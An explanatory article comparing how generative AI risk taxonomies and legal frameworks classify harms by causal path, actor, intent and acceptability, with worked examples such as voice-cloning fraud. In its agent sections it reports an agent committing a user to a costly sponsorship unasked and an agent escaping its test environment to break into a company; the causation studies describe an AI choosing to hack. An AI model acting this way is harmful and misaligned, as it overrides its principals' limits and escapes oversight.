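# How generative AI risk taxonomies classify harms by cause, actor and acceptability, and how they compare with legal risk tiers

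## What a risk taxonomy sorts, and what a grade means

Generative AI models learn patterns from a body of data and produce new text, images, audio or video resembling that data. Examples include chatbots, image generators and voice-cloning tools. A risk taxonomy divides actual or possible harms into defined categories. As generative AI spread, researchers, companies, standards bodies and legislators drew up such taxonomies for it. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect known risks, arrange them in a structure and then look for gaps.

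Many groups have built risk taxonomies, and the results differ a good deal. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), a paper from an auditing company, cites a count of at least 74 taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists more than 1,700 risks, while AIR 2024, which is drawn from regulations and company policies, has 314 risk types.

The basic vocabulary is older than AI. Harm is damage to people, their rights or interests, society or the environment. A hazard is something that could lead to harm, such as a tool that can clone anybody's voice. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period or number of uses, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk combines likelihood and severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk this way in its guide to generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*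 (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile.

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. If one scam call in 10,000 succeeds and takes $5,000, the expected loss is 50 cents a call. If one call in a million succeeds and takes $500,000, the expected loss is the same, but few people would treat the two risks as alike. This is one reason to show likelihood and severity separately.

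NIST notes that calling something harmful presumes a baseline that it makes worse, and that the right baseline is hard to choose when the complaint is a disparity between groups. For example, a chatbot that works well in English and poorly in a less common language may still leave speakers of that language better off than they were without it. NIST therefore uses examples in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI system at all. These cases are clear, but they leave open whether a tool counts as harmful if it helps everyone but helps some people much less than others.

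### Categories and grades

Categories sort cases by kind without ranking them. "Privacy" and "misinformation" are categories, and so are types of actor, such as developers and users. A grade places a case on an ordered scale, such as a severity score from 0 to 5 or a range from acceptable to unacceptable. Legal tiers can also be grades, like the four levels of the EU AI Act, which Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, lists as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

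Risk grades have an order, but the step from "limited" to "high" may not be the same size as the step from "high" to "unacceptable", so an average of such grades has no clear meaning.

The auditing scheme of Galdon Clavell and colleagues both categorises risks and grades them. Their worked example, in the category of personal information leakage, uses a published benchmark in which researchers placed an email address in the text given to GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and measured how often the model revealed it. The model did so 0% of the time with no prompting towards disclosure, 51% after one demonstration of a model disclosing such information, and 84% after three. The company's thresholds turn these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5. The overall grade follows the highest severity, so it is E on a scale from A to E.

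All three results belong to one category, yet their severities span nearly the whole scale. The grade also reflects a judgement beyond the measurement itself. Severity 5 begins at 30% for an address that the model memorised from its training data, but at 60% for one that a user typed in, because that user has some awareness of the exposure. The middle result, 51%, scored 4 but would have scored 5 if the address had come from the training data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the thresholds a first-pass calibration, so another auditor could reasonably set them differently.

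### Lists by type of harm

Most early taxonomies had categories but no grades. An online directory, *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, summarises 26 schemes, and a typical entry is a list of topics. One scheme for content moderation has five headings: sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassment. BeaverTails, a dataset for making models safer, has 14 headings. Lists like these suit people who label outputs or organise tests, because that work doesn't require a ranking.

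There are exceptions. The directory includes an early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ranks model capability in four tiers. Arda describes one scheme that divides risks by stage (training, deployment, spread through society) and another that sorts large-scale harms by whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

An influential early list came from the AI company DeepMind. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, identified 21 risks in six areas and gave a mechanism for each area:

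- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity arise when a model reproduces the unjust or abusive language in its training data.
- Information hazards arise when a model outputs private or dangerous information that its data contain or allow it to infer.
- Misinformation harms arise when a model assigns high probability to false or poor-quality statements.
- Malicious uses arise from people who set out to do harm.
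- Human-computer interaction harms arise from conversation, for example when a user trusts a human-like assistant too far.
- Automation, access and environmental harms arise when widely used applications benefit some groups much more than others.

These areas are based on different criteria. "Malicious uses" is defined by a person's intention, "misinformation" by a property of the output, and "human-computer interaction" by the setting in which people use the system. A fraudster's false message could go under either of the first two. Weidinger and colleagues also marked each risk as observed or anticipated, but they didn't rate its severity. The label records the state of the evidence, and an observed risk may be slight.

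They acknowledged that their list, finished in summer 2021, leaves out most harms from training models, as well as risks that depend on combining language with images or other media. In 2023, DeepMind researchers extended the scheme to generative AI systems. Arda reports that they kept "malicious use", with fraud as one example, and included a heading for harms to human autonomy and integrity.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks, numbered in alphabetical order. In a footnote, NIST suggests one possible grouping by source, which the right-hand column shortens.

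| Risk | What it covers | Suggested source |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content in a confident tone | Model |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice to self-harm or break the law | Model |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or unmasking of personal data | Model, misuse and society |
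| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources | Society |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Amplified bias, uneven performance, overly uniform output | Model |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unwarranted aversion, emotional entanglement | Misuse |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content, including disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new weak points in AI systems | Misuse |
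| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying, exposure of trade secrets | Society |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material, intimate images without consent | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Outside data or components that nobody can trace or has properly vetted | Model |

Data privacy appears under all three sources, so you can't tell the source of a harm from its type alone. The grouping is also rough in placing human-AI configuration under misuse, since someone who grows too attached to a chatbot isn't really misusing it.

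The Profile appears to be unrevised, since NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* lists no version later than July 2024. The general framework it belongs to is changing, however. A White House plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). If NIST applied the same instruction to the Profile, it would affect at least three of the 12 risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework for public comment, now called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

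### Three questions about one phone call

Lists like these leave three questions open about any particular case: how the harm arose, who caused it and who suffered it, and how acceptable it is.

The people involved usually have one of a few roles, though one organisation can hold several. A developer builds the model or system. The EU AI Act's nearest term is "provider", the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A deployer puts the system into professional use, a user operates it, and a third party is affected by it without using it.

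Third parties are easy to overlook. NIST's definition of "AI actors", taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, covers those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", which a victim may not have done. The division of responsibility among the active parties is also unsettled. A November bulletin from NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying it across developers, deployers and users as future work.

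A common kind of fraud shows how the questions can have different answers. A criminal clones the voice of someone's relative, calls with an invented emergency and asks for money. CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission warned families about such calls in November 2026. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a California case in which a man told a mother that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. The daughter was at work the whole time, but the mother followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico.

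Someone obtained a sample of the daughter's voice, and a cloning tool turned it into new speech. The caller played the speech to the mother, who believed it and paid. The generated audio did no damage until the caller used it to deceive her, so whether the harm is classed as direct or indirect depends on how much weight a taxonomy gives to the caller's action.

The criminal is the causing actor, but the company behind the tool may have contributed by omission. Arshad cites a Consumer Reports assessment of six voice-cloning products, four of which had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent; users only had to tick a box saying that they had the right to clone the voice. The report of the California case doesn't identify the tool. The mother and daughter are both affected parties, though neither needed to use the system. The mother lost money and spent five hours in fear, and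 the daughter lost control of her own voice. NIST's list includes fraudulent impersonation, which mainly harmed the mother, under information integrity, and the use of a voice without permission, which mainly harmed the daughter, under intellectual property.

Acceptability depends on what is being judged. Nobody would defend the call, but the cloning tool may also help people who have lost their speech, and an assessor could accept it if the company checks consent. Someone judging the whole practice would want to know its scale, but there is little evidence. The Gallup survey that Arshad cites estimates that scams cost 15 million American adults about $68 billion in 2025, and that 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. Those scams' share of the losses could be higher or lower than 12%, and victims don't always realise that AI was involved.

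The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. In 2024 fraudsters used deepfakes of a chief financial officer and other colleagues on a video call to trick a finance worker in Hong Kong into paying out about $25.6 million. The path and the actor who caused the harm are much the same as in the California case, but the loss is more than 4,000 times as large. If a bank's chatbot invented an account number and a customer sent $5,400 to a stranger as a result, the financial loss would equal the mother's, but no criminal would be involved.

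The law can also treat two cases differently even when the victim's experience is the same. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the European Commission's examples of banned manipulation, which include a chatbot that itself impersonates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice, causing scams and significant harm. A criminal who misuses a lawful voice-cloning tool is a different case, because the deception lies in one person's use of the product.

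"Unacceptable risk" can therefore mean an assessor's finding that the expected harm is too great, or a company's rule for halting a model's development or release. It can also be the common name for a legal ban, which applies when a practice meets the conditions in a statute, regardless of how much harm an assessor expects.

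## Direct and indirect harm

A harm's causal path is the series of events that leads from an AI system to the harm. In the California voice-cloning fraud, the caller used a clone of the daughter's voice, made from a recording, to get her mother to pay. Knowing the path shows where someone could have interrupted it. The toolmaker could have checked that the speaker consented, and the money-transfer company could have delayed the payment. The tool's electricity use can also cause harm, but by a different path, and neither step would reduce that use.

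The path also matters in deciding who should pay. Liability usually requires that the defendant's conduct was a "but-for" cause, one without which the harm wouldn't have happened. Many things pass that test. The mother would have kept her money without the criminal, without her own decision to pay, and probably without the cloning tool, so a court has to choose among these causes, and the label "fraud" doesn't help it do so.

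### Three meanings of "indirect"

People call a harm indirect for at least three different reasons:

- It passes through another person's act. Someone uses a model's output to do damage, or believes it and acts on it.
- It comes from the resources that go into building and running the system, such as electricity, water, minerals and labour. The people it affects may have nothing to do with the output.
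- It accumulates across society. Many uses, each of them slight or harmless, add up to a change in a market, an institution or a habit.

A harm can be indirect in more than one of these senses. When a customer generates a picture instead of commissioning one, the illustrator's loss depends on the customer's choice, and it becomes serious only when many customers do the same. These harms also need different remedies. A filter that blocks fraudulent requests may stop some criminals, but it won't make a data centre's power supply cleaner or bring back an illustrator's customers.

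### Where three schemes draw the line

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) divides all harms into two domains. Direct harms result from the use of AI outputs or from the actions of AI agents. They include cyberattacks, infrastructure failures, dangerous content, deception and discrimination. "Negative externalities" are harms that AI outputs don't directly cause, including those that result from the resources AI requires. (In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction.) Examples are pollution and labour abuses in making hardware, the energy needed to run it, and conflict between countries over AI.

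This scheme counts fraud as a direct harm, so a criminal's involvement doesn't make a harm indirect. Gipiškis and colleagues separately record whether a person, an AI system or both triggered the risk, and whether anyone intended it. They also have a heading for harms that arise even though no component fails. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between trading algorithms, each working as intended, helped cause a brief stock market collapse.

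The distinction between direct and indirect harm is easy to apply to a fraud or a power station, but harder to apply to social change. The taxonomy classifies "economic harm" as direct and "societal inequality" as an externality, though one often leads to the other. It also treats directness as a matter of degree, describing societal harms as "less direct" than harmful content even though both are in the direct domain.

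*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers by what the evaluator examines. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, the human interaction layer covers people using the system, and the systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. One risk can appear at all three layers. For misinformation, an evaluator could measure how often a model makes factual errors, whether users believe them, and whether trust in shared sources of news declines.

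These layers resemble steps from direct to indirect harm, but Weidinger and colleagues don't rank them by time or importance, and they describe the boundaries as gradual. The layers are mainly useful for showing what an evaluation has left out. Most of the existing evaluations the researchers collected in October 2023 were at the capability layer. Such evaluations can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, but not how many patients will follow it.

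Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, leave causes out on purpose. They wanted categories that the public, journalists and campaigners could use for any technology. A working group of more than 25 volunteers drew on a public repository of over 1,500 incidents and issues, and revised the categories as members tried them out on real cases. The result has nine types of harm:

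- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

These are divided into 69 specific harms, such as bodily injury and livelihood loss. One incident can involve several of them. An annotator marks each harm as "actual" if public sources state that it happened, or "potential" if they suggest it is reasonably likely.

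Several definitions cover damage that a system causes "directly or indirectly", so an annotator can record the harm without determining its cause. This is practical because news reports often describe a victim's injury more fully than its cause. But "bodily injury" then covers both a worker struck by a robot and a patient misled by a chatbot, cases that call for different remedies. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest adding causes later, but expect this to require more interpretation.

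### "Directly or indirectly" in incident reporting

Two widely used definitions mention both direct and indirect causation and treat them alike. One is the OECD's definition of an AI incident in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the definition as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't is an "AI hazard".

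The EU AI Act uses the same phrase to define a "serious incident", but with a narrower list of harms. The list covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities.

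The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "directly or indirectly" to mean that the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without the incident. For example, an AI system indirectly causes harm if it misreads a medical image and a physician relies on the analysis and gives the wrong treatment. Without the words "or indirectly", the provider could argue that the physician caused the injury and that there was nothing to report. The phrase makes the event reportable to a regulator without deciding who is liable.

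Under the draft, the European Commission would count only cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would exclude incidents due to users' unexpected errors. The draft sets no maximum number of steps between the system and the harm.

### The same three cases under each scheme

The table shows how the schemes would probably classify three cases: a user falls ill after following a chatbot's advice to take too much of a medicine, the data centre that runs the chatbot uses energy, and artists lose income to image generators. Some entries are interpretations, because the schemes don't discuss these exact cases.

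| Scheme | Wrong dose | Data centre's energy use | Artists' lost income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Direct: dangerous content or misinformation | Externality: running hardware | Unclear: "economic harm" is direct, "societal inequality" is an externality |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Capability (the error) and human interaction (the user's reliance on it) | Capability (energy per response) and systemic impact (effect on the environment) | Systemic impact: the creative economy |
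| Abercrombie and colleagues | Bodily injury, and perhaps over-reliance | Excessive energy consumption, carbon emissions | Livelihood loss, and copyright loss if someone misused their work |
| OECD incident | Yes: injury to health | Possibly, if it harms the environment or a community | Possibly, if it involves a breach of intellectual property rights or harms a community |
| AI Act serious incident | Yes, if the harm to health is serious | Probably not, without an incident or malfunction | Probably not, for the same reason |

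Gipiškis and colleagues classify the wrong dose as direct harm because it results from using an output. The Commission treats its closest example, the physician who trusts a faulty analysis, as indirect causation because a human decision comes between the analysis and the harm. Anyone who combines records from different schemes would have to check what each scheme means by "direct" and "indirect".

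The data centre draws power whether or not anybody believes the chatbot, so its emissions depend on fewer human decisions than the patient's illness does. They are "indirect" only in that they come from resources and not from outputs. The AI Act's definition probably excludes them because a data centre can strain a local grid while the AI works as its designers intended.

A serious incident doesn't always have to be reported under Article 73. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the chatbot might not be one. If it is an AI medical device, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

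### How people choose among causes

Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so ordinary people's judgments are worth studying. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. The first had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each. Everyone read a short story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

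In the first experiment, a user told the AI to make money, and the AI decided to do so by hacking. The average causal rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for the user. The effect size (the average gap between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that gap) was 0.78, just below the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided, and the third swapped the roles of human and AI.

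| What happened in the story | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the AI to hack | 82 | 62 | 0.52 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 0.69 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 0.58 |
| AI orders the human to hack | 83 | 57 | 0.67 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 92 | 25 to 27 | About 1.8 |

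The last effect size follows from the reported test statistic; the paper prints 0.28, which doesn't fit the other figures.

Closeness to a harm evidently doesn't determine on its own whom people see as its cause or blame for it. When the human ordered the hacking, the AI was closer to the loss because it carried out the theft, but people still rated the human as the greater cause. The gap in blame was even wider, at 87 for the human and 47 for the AI.

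It is less clear how much the AI's independence matters. When the AI chose hacking by itself, the user had not asked for anything illegal, so the user's lower rating may reflect the innocent request rather than the AI's independence. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference to the causal ratings. In the first experiment, 26% of participants' written explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned the breaking of a norm.

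The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either failed to run a security test or ignored one showing that the system could attack banks. People rated the developer as a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, especially when the user's request was innocent, but barely changed the AI's.

In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, the tool scored 78 and the language model 69. The user scored 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment, despite making the same request. A lawyer might therefore be able to make a user look less responsible by describing the system's parts separately.

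All five experiments concern one kind of crime, and participants didn't have to weigh conflicting evidence as jurors do. The results are more relevant to fraud and misuse than to energy use or lost commissions, where there may be no wrongdoer to identify.

### Foreseeability and the number of steps

If any human choice along the way makes a harm indirect, nearly all harm from generative AI is indirect, and the category is of little use for sorting harms. Generative AI mostly produces text, images and sound, and somebody usually has to believe, send or act on these before they do damage. For example, a patient chooses to take the medicine a chatbot recommends, and a criminal chooses to make a scam call. Abusive output that distresses its reader is an exception. People also make choices before there is any output. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that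 they decide what a model optimises for, select its training data, choose where to deploy it and write the prompts.

Hilbert proposes grading responsibility by how specific each actor's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was, and compares a language model to a die. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way intends that result, while someone who makes a fair die intends only the range of results but can foresee that the same number will occasionally come up many times in a row. If such a streak would do damage, a clear warning from the maker might shift responsibility to the person who throws the die.

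In the same way, no developer decides that a chatbot will recommend a particular wrong dose. But developers know that models make factual errors and that people ask them about medicines, so they can expect some users to follow bad advice. They should foresee the user's decision as part of the harm, and it doesn't excuse them. This answers the objection well and fits the Commission's limit of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

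However, whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. It is easy to foresee that someone will rely on an error, but impossible to foresee that a particular patient will take a particular dose on a particular day. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that foreseeing a general kind of failure can establish a duty of care, but argues that this doesn't determine how a court should divide fault among several parties.

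For advice, Yao would also consider whether the person relying on it had a fair chance to check it. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. Lawyers can look up cases and have a duty to do so. If the software had presented the invented decisions as real and hidden how uncertain they were, Yao would put some of the liability on the developer. Most patients are less able to check a dose than a lawyer is to check a citation, so the same reasoning suggests a larger share of liability for the developer of a medical chatbot.

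Foreseeability is also less helpful for harms that come from resource use or build up slowly. A data centre's operator can predict its electricity consumption quite accurately, and the makers of image generators could expect some artists to lose work. These predictions don't show that anyone broke a duty, or which change would reduce the harm. Foreseeability is the better guide to responsibility, but preventing a harm still requires knowing how it comes about.

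### When an agent acts by itself

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email or a payment account. Yao describes a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had chosen the goal and let the agent act for him, but nobody reviewed the sponsorship agreement before the agent made it.

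Yao would first ask whether the harmful step was a means to the user's goal. If it was, as in Davos, the user resembles a client who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer could then be liable for letting the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent power to sign contracts might share the fault. If the agent had replaced the user's goal with another, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, with no need to prove carelessness.

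These proposals are not settled law, but California's AB 316 already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't liable because the system acted autonomously.

A more extreme case shows why counting steps works badly for agents. Hilbert describes a test in which operators switched off an agent's safety controls and told it to score well on a security benchmark. The agent escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the four-and-a-half-day campaign. If responsibility faded with each step, the operators would have almost none, even though they chose the objective and removed the controls. Hilbert argues that human responsibility would end only if a system could replace its objectives with ones that did not derive from human input, and that no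 existing system can do this.

Agents also remove a chance to catch mistakes. A patient can decide not to follow a chatbot's advice, but an agent's user may learn of a decision only after it has taken effect. Yao therefore proposes that agents describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. Any resulting harm would then be indirect in one sense, because the user had approved the action. But the confirmation would protect the user only if the agent described the action clearly enough for the user to judge it.

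## Who causes the harm and who suffers it

Many taxonomies sort harms by actor, because counting the steps between an AI system and an injury doesn't show who should have acted differently. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. If a criminal tampered with the chatbot, the police should look for the criminal and the company should fix its security. If the company never tested the chatbot's medical advice, a regulator can fine it and a court can make it pay damages. If the company tested carefully and the model failed in a way nobody knew about, punishment would achieve little, and engineers need to find the fault. All three cases would fall under the same heading in a list of harm types, because the patient's injury is the same.

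Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to regulation in *The AI Risk Repository*. They suggest training requirements for risks that come from human decisions, and technical standards for risks that come from the actions of AI systems. The remedy also depends on the actor's intent, because training may help a careless employee but won't stop a fraudster. Some AI companies also consider how skilled an attacker would have to be.

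### Cause, victim and prevention

The party best placed to prevent a harm may be neither the one that causes it nor the one that suffers it. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a 2025 conference talk by Li and Bickersteth, describes four incidents in which these roles are divided differently. The last column of the table is an interpretation and doesn't come from the talk.

| Incident | Causing actor | Affected party | Well placed to prevent it |
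|---|---|---|---|
| A Colorado lawyer filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | The lawyer, together with ChatGPT | The lawyer and his client | The lawyer, by looking up the cases |
| Two men in China fed deepfake videos into a tax authority's face check and issued fake invoices | The two men | The tax authority, which lost 500 million yuan (about $76 million) | The tax authority, by checking that the video came from a live camera |
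| OpenAI transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4 | OpenAI | People whose videos it used | OpenAI, and perhaps YouTube's owner, Google |
| Koko, a mental health non-profit, used GPT-3 to support 4,000 people; critics said it lacked their informed consent | Koko | The people seeking support | Koko |

The Chinese tax authority was the victim of the fraud and could also have stopped it, though that doesn't put it at fault. The Colorado lawyer's client, by contrast, suffered from the error but had little chance of catching it.

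It isn't always obvious who the user is. Li and Bickersteth count the people who sought support from Koko as end users. But Koko says an intermediary evaluated GPT-3's responses before passing them on, so one could also call the intermediary the user and the people seeking support third parties.

### The MIT causal taxonomy

The MIT AI Risk Repository has a "causal taxonomy" that covers causes and leaves out victims. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous by timing and cause, and revised it in three rounds as they found risks that didn't fit. A coder now makes three choices for each risk:

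1. Entity: a human or an AI system caused the risk through a decision or action. "Other" covers interactions between the two, as well as descriptions that leave the cause unclear.
2. Intent: the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal (intentional) or an unexpected one (unintentional). "Other" means that the description doesn't settle this.
3. Timing: the risk occurs before or after deployment, which is the point at which end users and not just developers are using the product. "Other" covers risks that span both periods or have no clear time, such as the electricity that a model needs for training and use.

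For example, a scam that uses a cloned voice counts as human, intentional and post-deployment. If a chatbot makes up a drug dose, that counts as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. A programmer's mistake that leaves a model open to attack counts as human, unintentional and pre-deployment.

"Intentional" has a broad meaning here. A company that expects its product to harm some people, and accepts this for the sake of profit, could count as causing the harm intentionally even if it would rather avoid the harm.

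The descriptions of 1,480 risks, or 86%, were detailed enough to classify. Of these, 42% had an AI cause, 38% a human cause and 20% another or unclear cause. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. 62% of the risks occurred after deployment and 13% before it. The next table shows the share in each combination.

| Timing | Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
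| Pre-deployment | Human | 2% | 3% | Under 2% |
| | AI | Under 2% | 2% | Under 2% |
| | Other | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Post-deployment | Human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| | AI | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| | Other | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Other timing | Human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| | AI | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| | Other | Under 2% | 2% | 8% |

Almost a third of the risks fall into two categories: people deliberately causing harm with a deployed system (18%) and deployed systems causing harm by accident (14%). Regardless of timing, about 23% of risks are caused intentionally by people and 9% unintentionally, while most of those caused by AI systems are accidental. The 9% includes carelessness by both developers and users, which seems low given how much of liability law concerns carelessness.

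The wording of the original frameworks may explain part of this. The coders classified each risk as the framework presented it and tried not to add interpretations. Their guidance gives choosing poor training data as an example of a human cause, and a system developing biases from incomplete training data as an example of an unintentional risk. Both could describe the same event. The coders would attribute it to humans if a framework described developers choosing skewed data, but probably to AI if it described the model picking up a bias. The 42% therefore measures how often the frameworks describe an AI system as the cause.

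The percentages also don't show how often each kind of harm happens, because a risk counts once for every framework that lists it. Three of the 74 frameworks are related DeepMind taxonomies from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so a risk that appears in all three can count three times. A companion project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, classifies reported events. The small pre-deployment share could mean that little goes wrong during development, or that the people who write frameworks don't hear about what does.

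### Accountability, and the International AI Safety Report

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort only those harms that are large enough to affect a whole society. Their criterion is accountability, which they assess by asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types:

- Diffusion of responsibility: many separate creators contribute to the harm, and nobody in particular is accountable.
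- Bigger than expected: the creators didn't expect much impact at all, as when a research prototype leaks.
- Worse than expected: the creators wanted a large impact, but it turned out to be harmful.
- Wilful indifference: the creators knowingly allow harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.
- Criminal weaponisation: criminals build or use AI to do damage.
- State weaponisation: states do so in war or law enforcement.

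Critch and Russell's scheme separates a company that made an honest mistake from one that didn't care, which matters to a regulator choosing a penalty. It also has a category for harm to which many companies each contribute a little. The MIT taxonomy has no such category. When Slattery and colleagues coded the risks in Critch and Russell's paper, they assigned them all to humans or AI systems and none to "other", so their coding doesn't distinguish harm caused by one accountable company from harm caused by many unaccountable ones.

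The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks into three categories. Malicious use covers manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and criminal uses of AI-generated content. Malfunctions are reliability failures and loss of control over AI systems. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The report classifies harms as malicious use when a person intends them, as malfunctions when a system fails, and as systemic risks when their effects spread widely. In terms of cause, the systemic category is largely for harms that involve neither a wrongdoer nor a fault. For example, someone can lose a job to a system that works perfectly and is used by an employer who means no harm. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition covers only risks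 at the frontier of AI capabilities, so a data centre's emissions now fall outside all three categories.

Each scheme classifies the patient's wrong dose differently. It is an unintentional, AI-caused risk in the MIT taxonomy and would be a malfunction in Bengio and colleagues' categories. Neither label refers to the company. Critch and Russell's scheme would apply only if such errors injured people on a very large scale. The harm would then be worse than expected if the company had sincerely believed that the chatbot would improve public health. The company would be wilfully indifferent if it knew that the chatbot would injure many people and launched it anyway to gain customers. Responsibility would be diffuse if dozens of companies had trained their models on one another's mistakes.

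An engineer could start work with the label "malfunction". A regulator would learn more from Critch and Russell's types, but to apply them would need evidence of what the company knew, which news reports seldom contain.

### What 499 incidents show

These schemes classify possible risks, but *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies reported incidents and records who suffered as well as what went wrong. The researchers combined two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and picked out by hand the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They left out the OECD's incident monitor because software compiles it and it defines incidents more broadly.

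Two researchers practised together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two affected parties, up to two harms, and any number of "failure modes", meaning the technical or human problems that contributed to it. If an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, they chose the most severe.

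When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed that someone had. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down. It was unclear whether this was the wrong decision, so they coded it as if it was. The data are therefore more useful for identifying possible harms than for measuring how much harm occurred.

The final list has 41 harms in 12 categories. Because an incident can have two harms, the counts add up to more than 499.

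| Category of harm | Times coded | Most common harm in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
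| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Loss of money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Exclusion and cyberattacks (11 each) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Loss of life (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution and energy use (1 each) |

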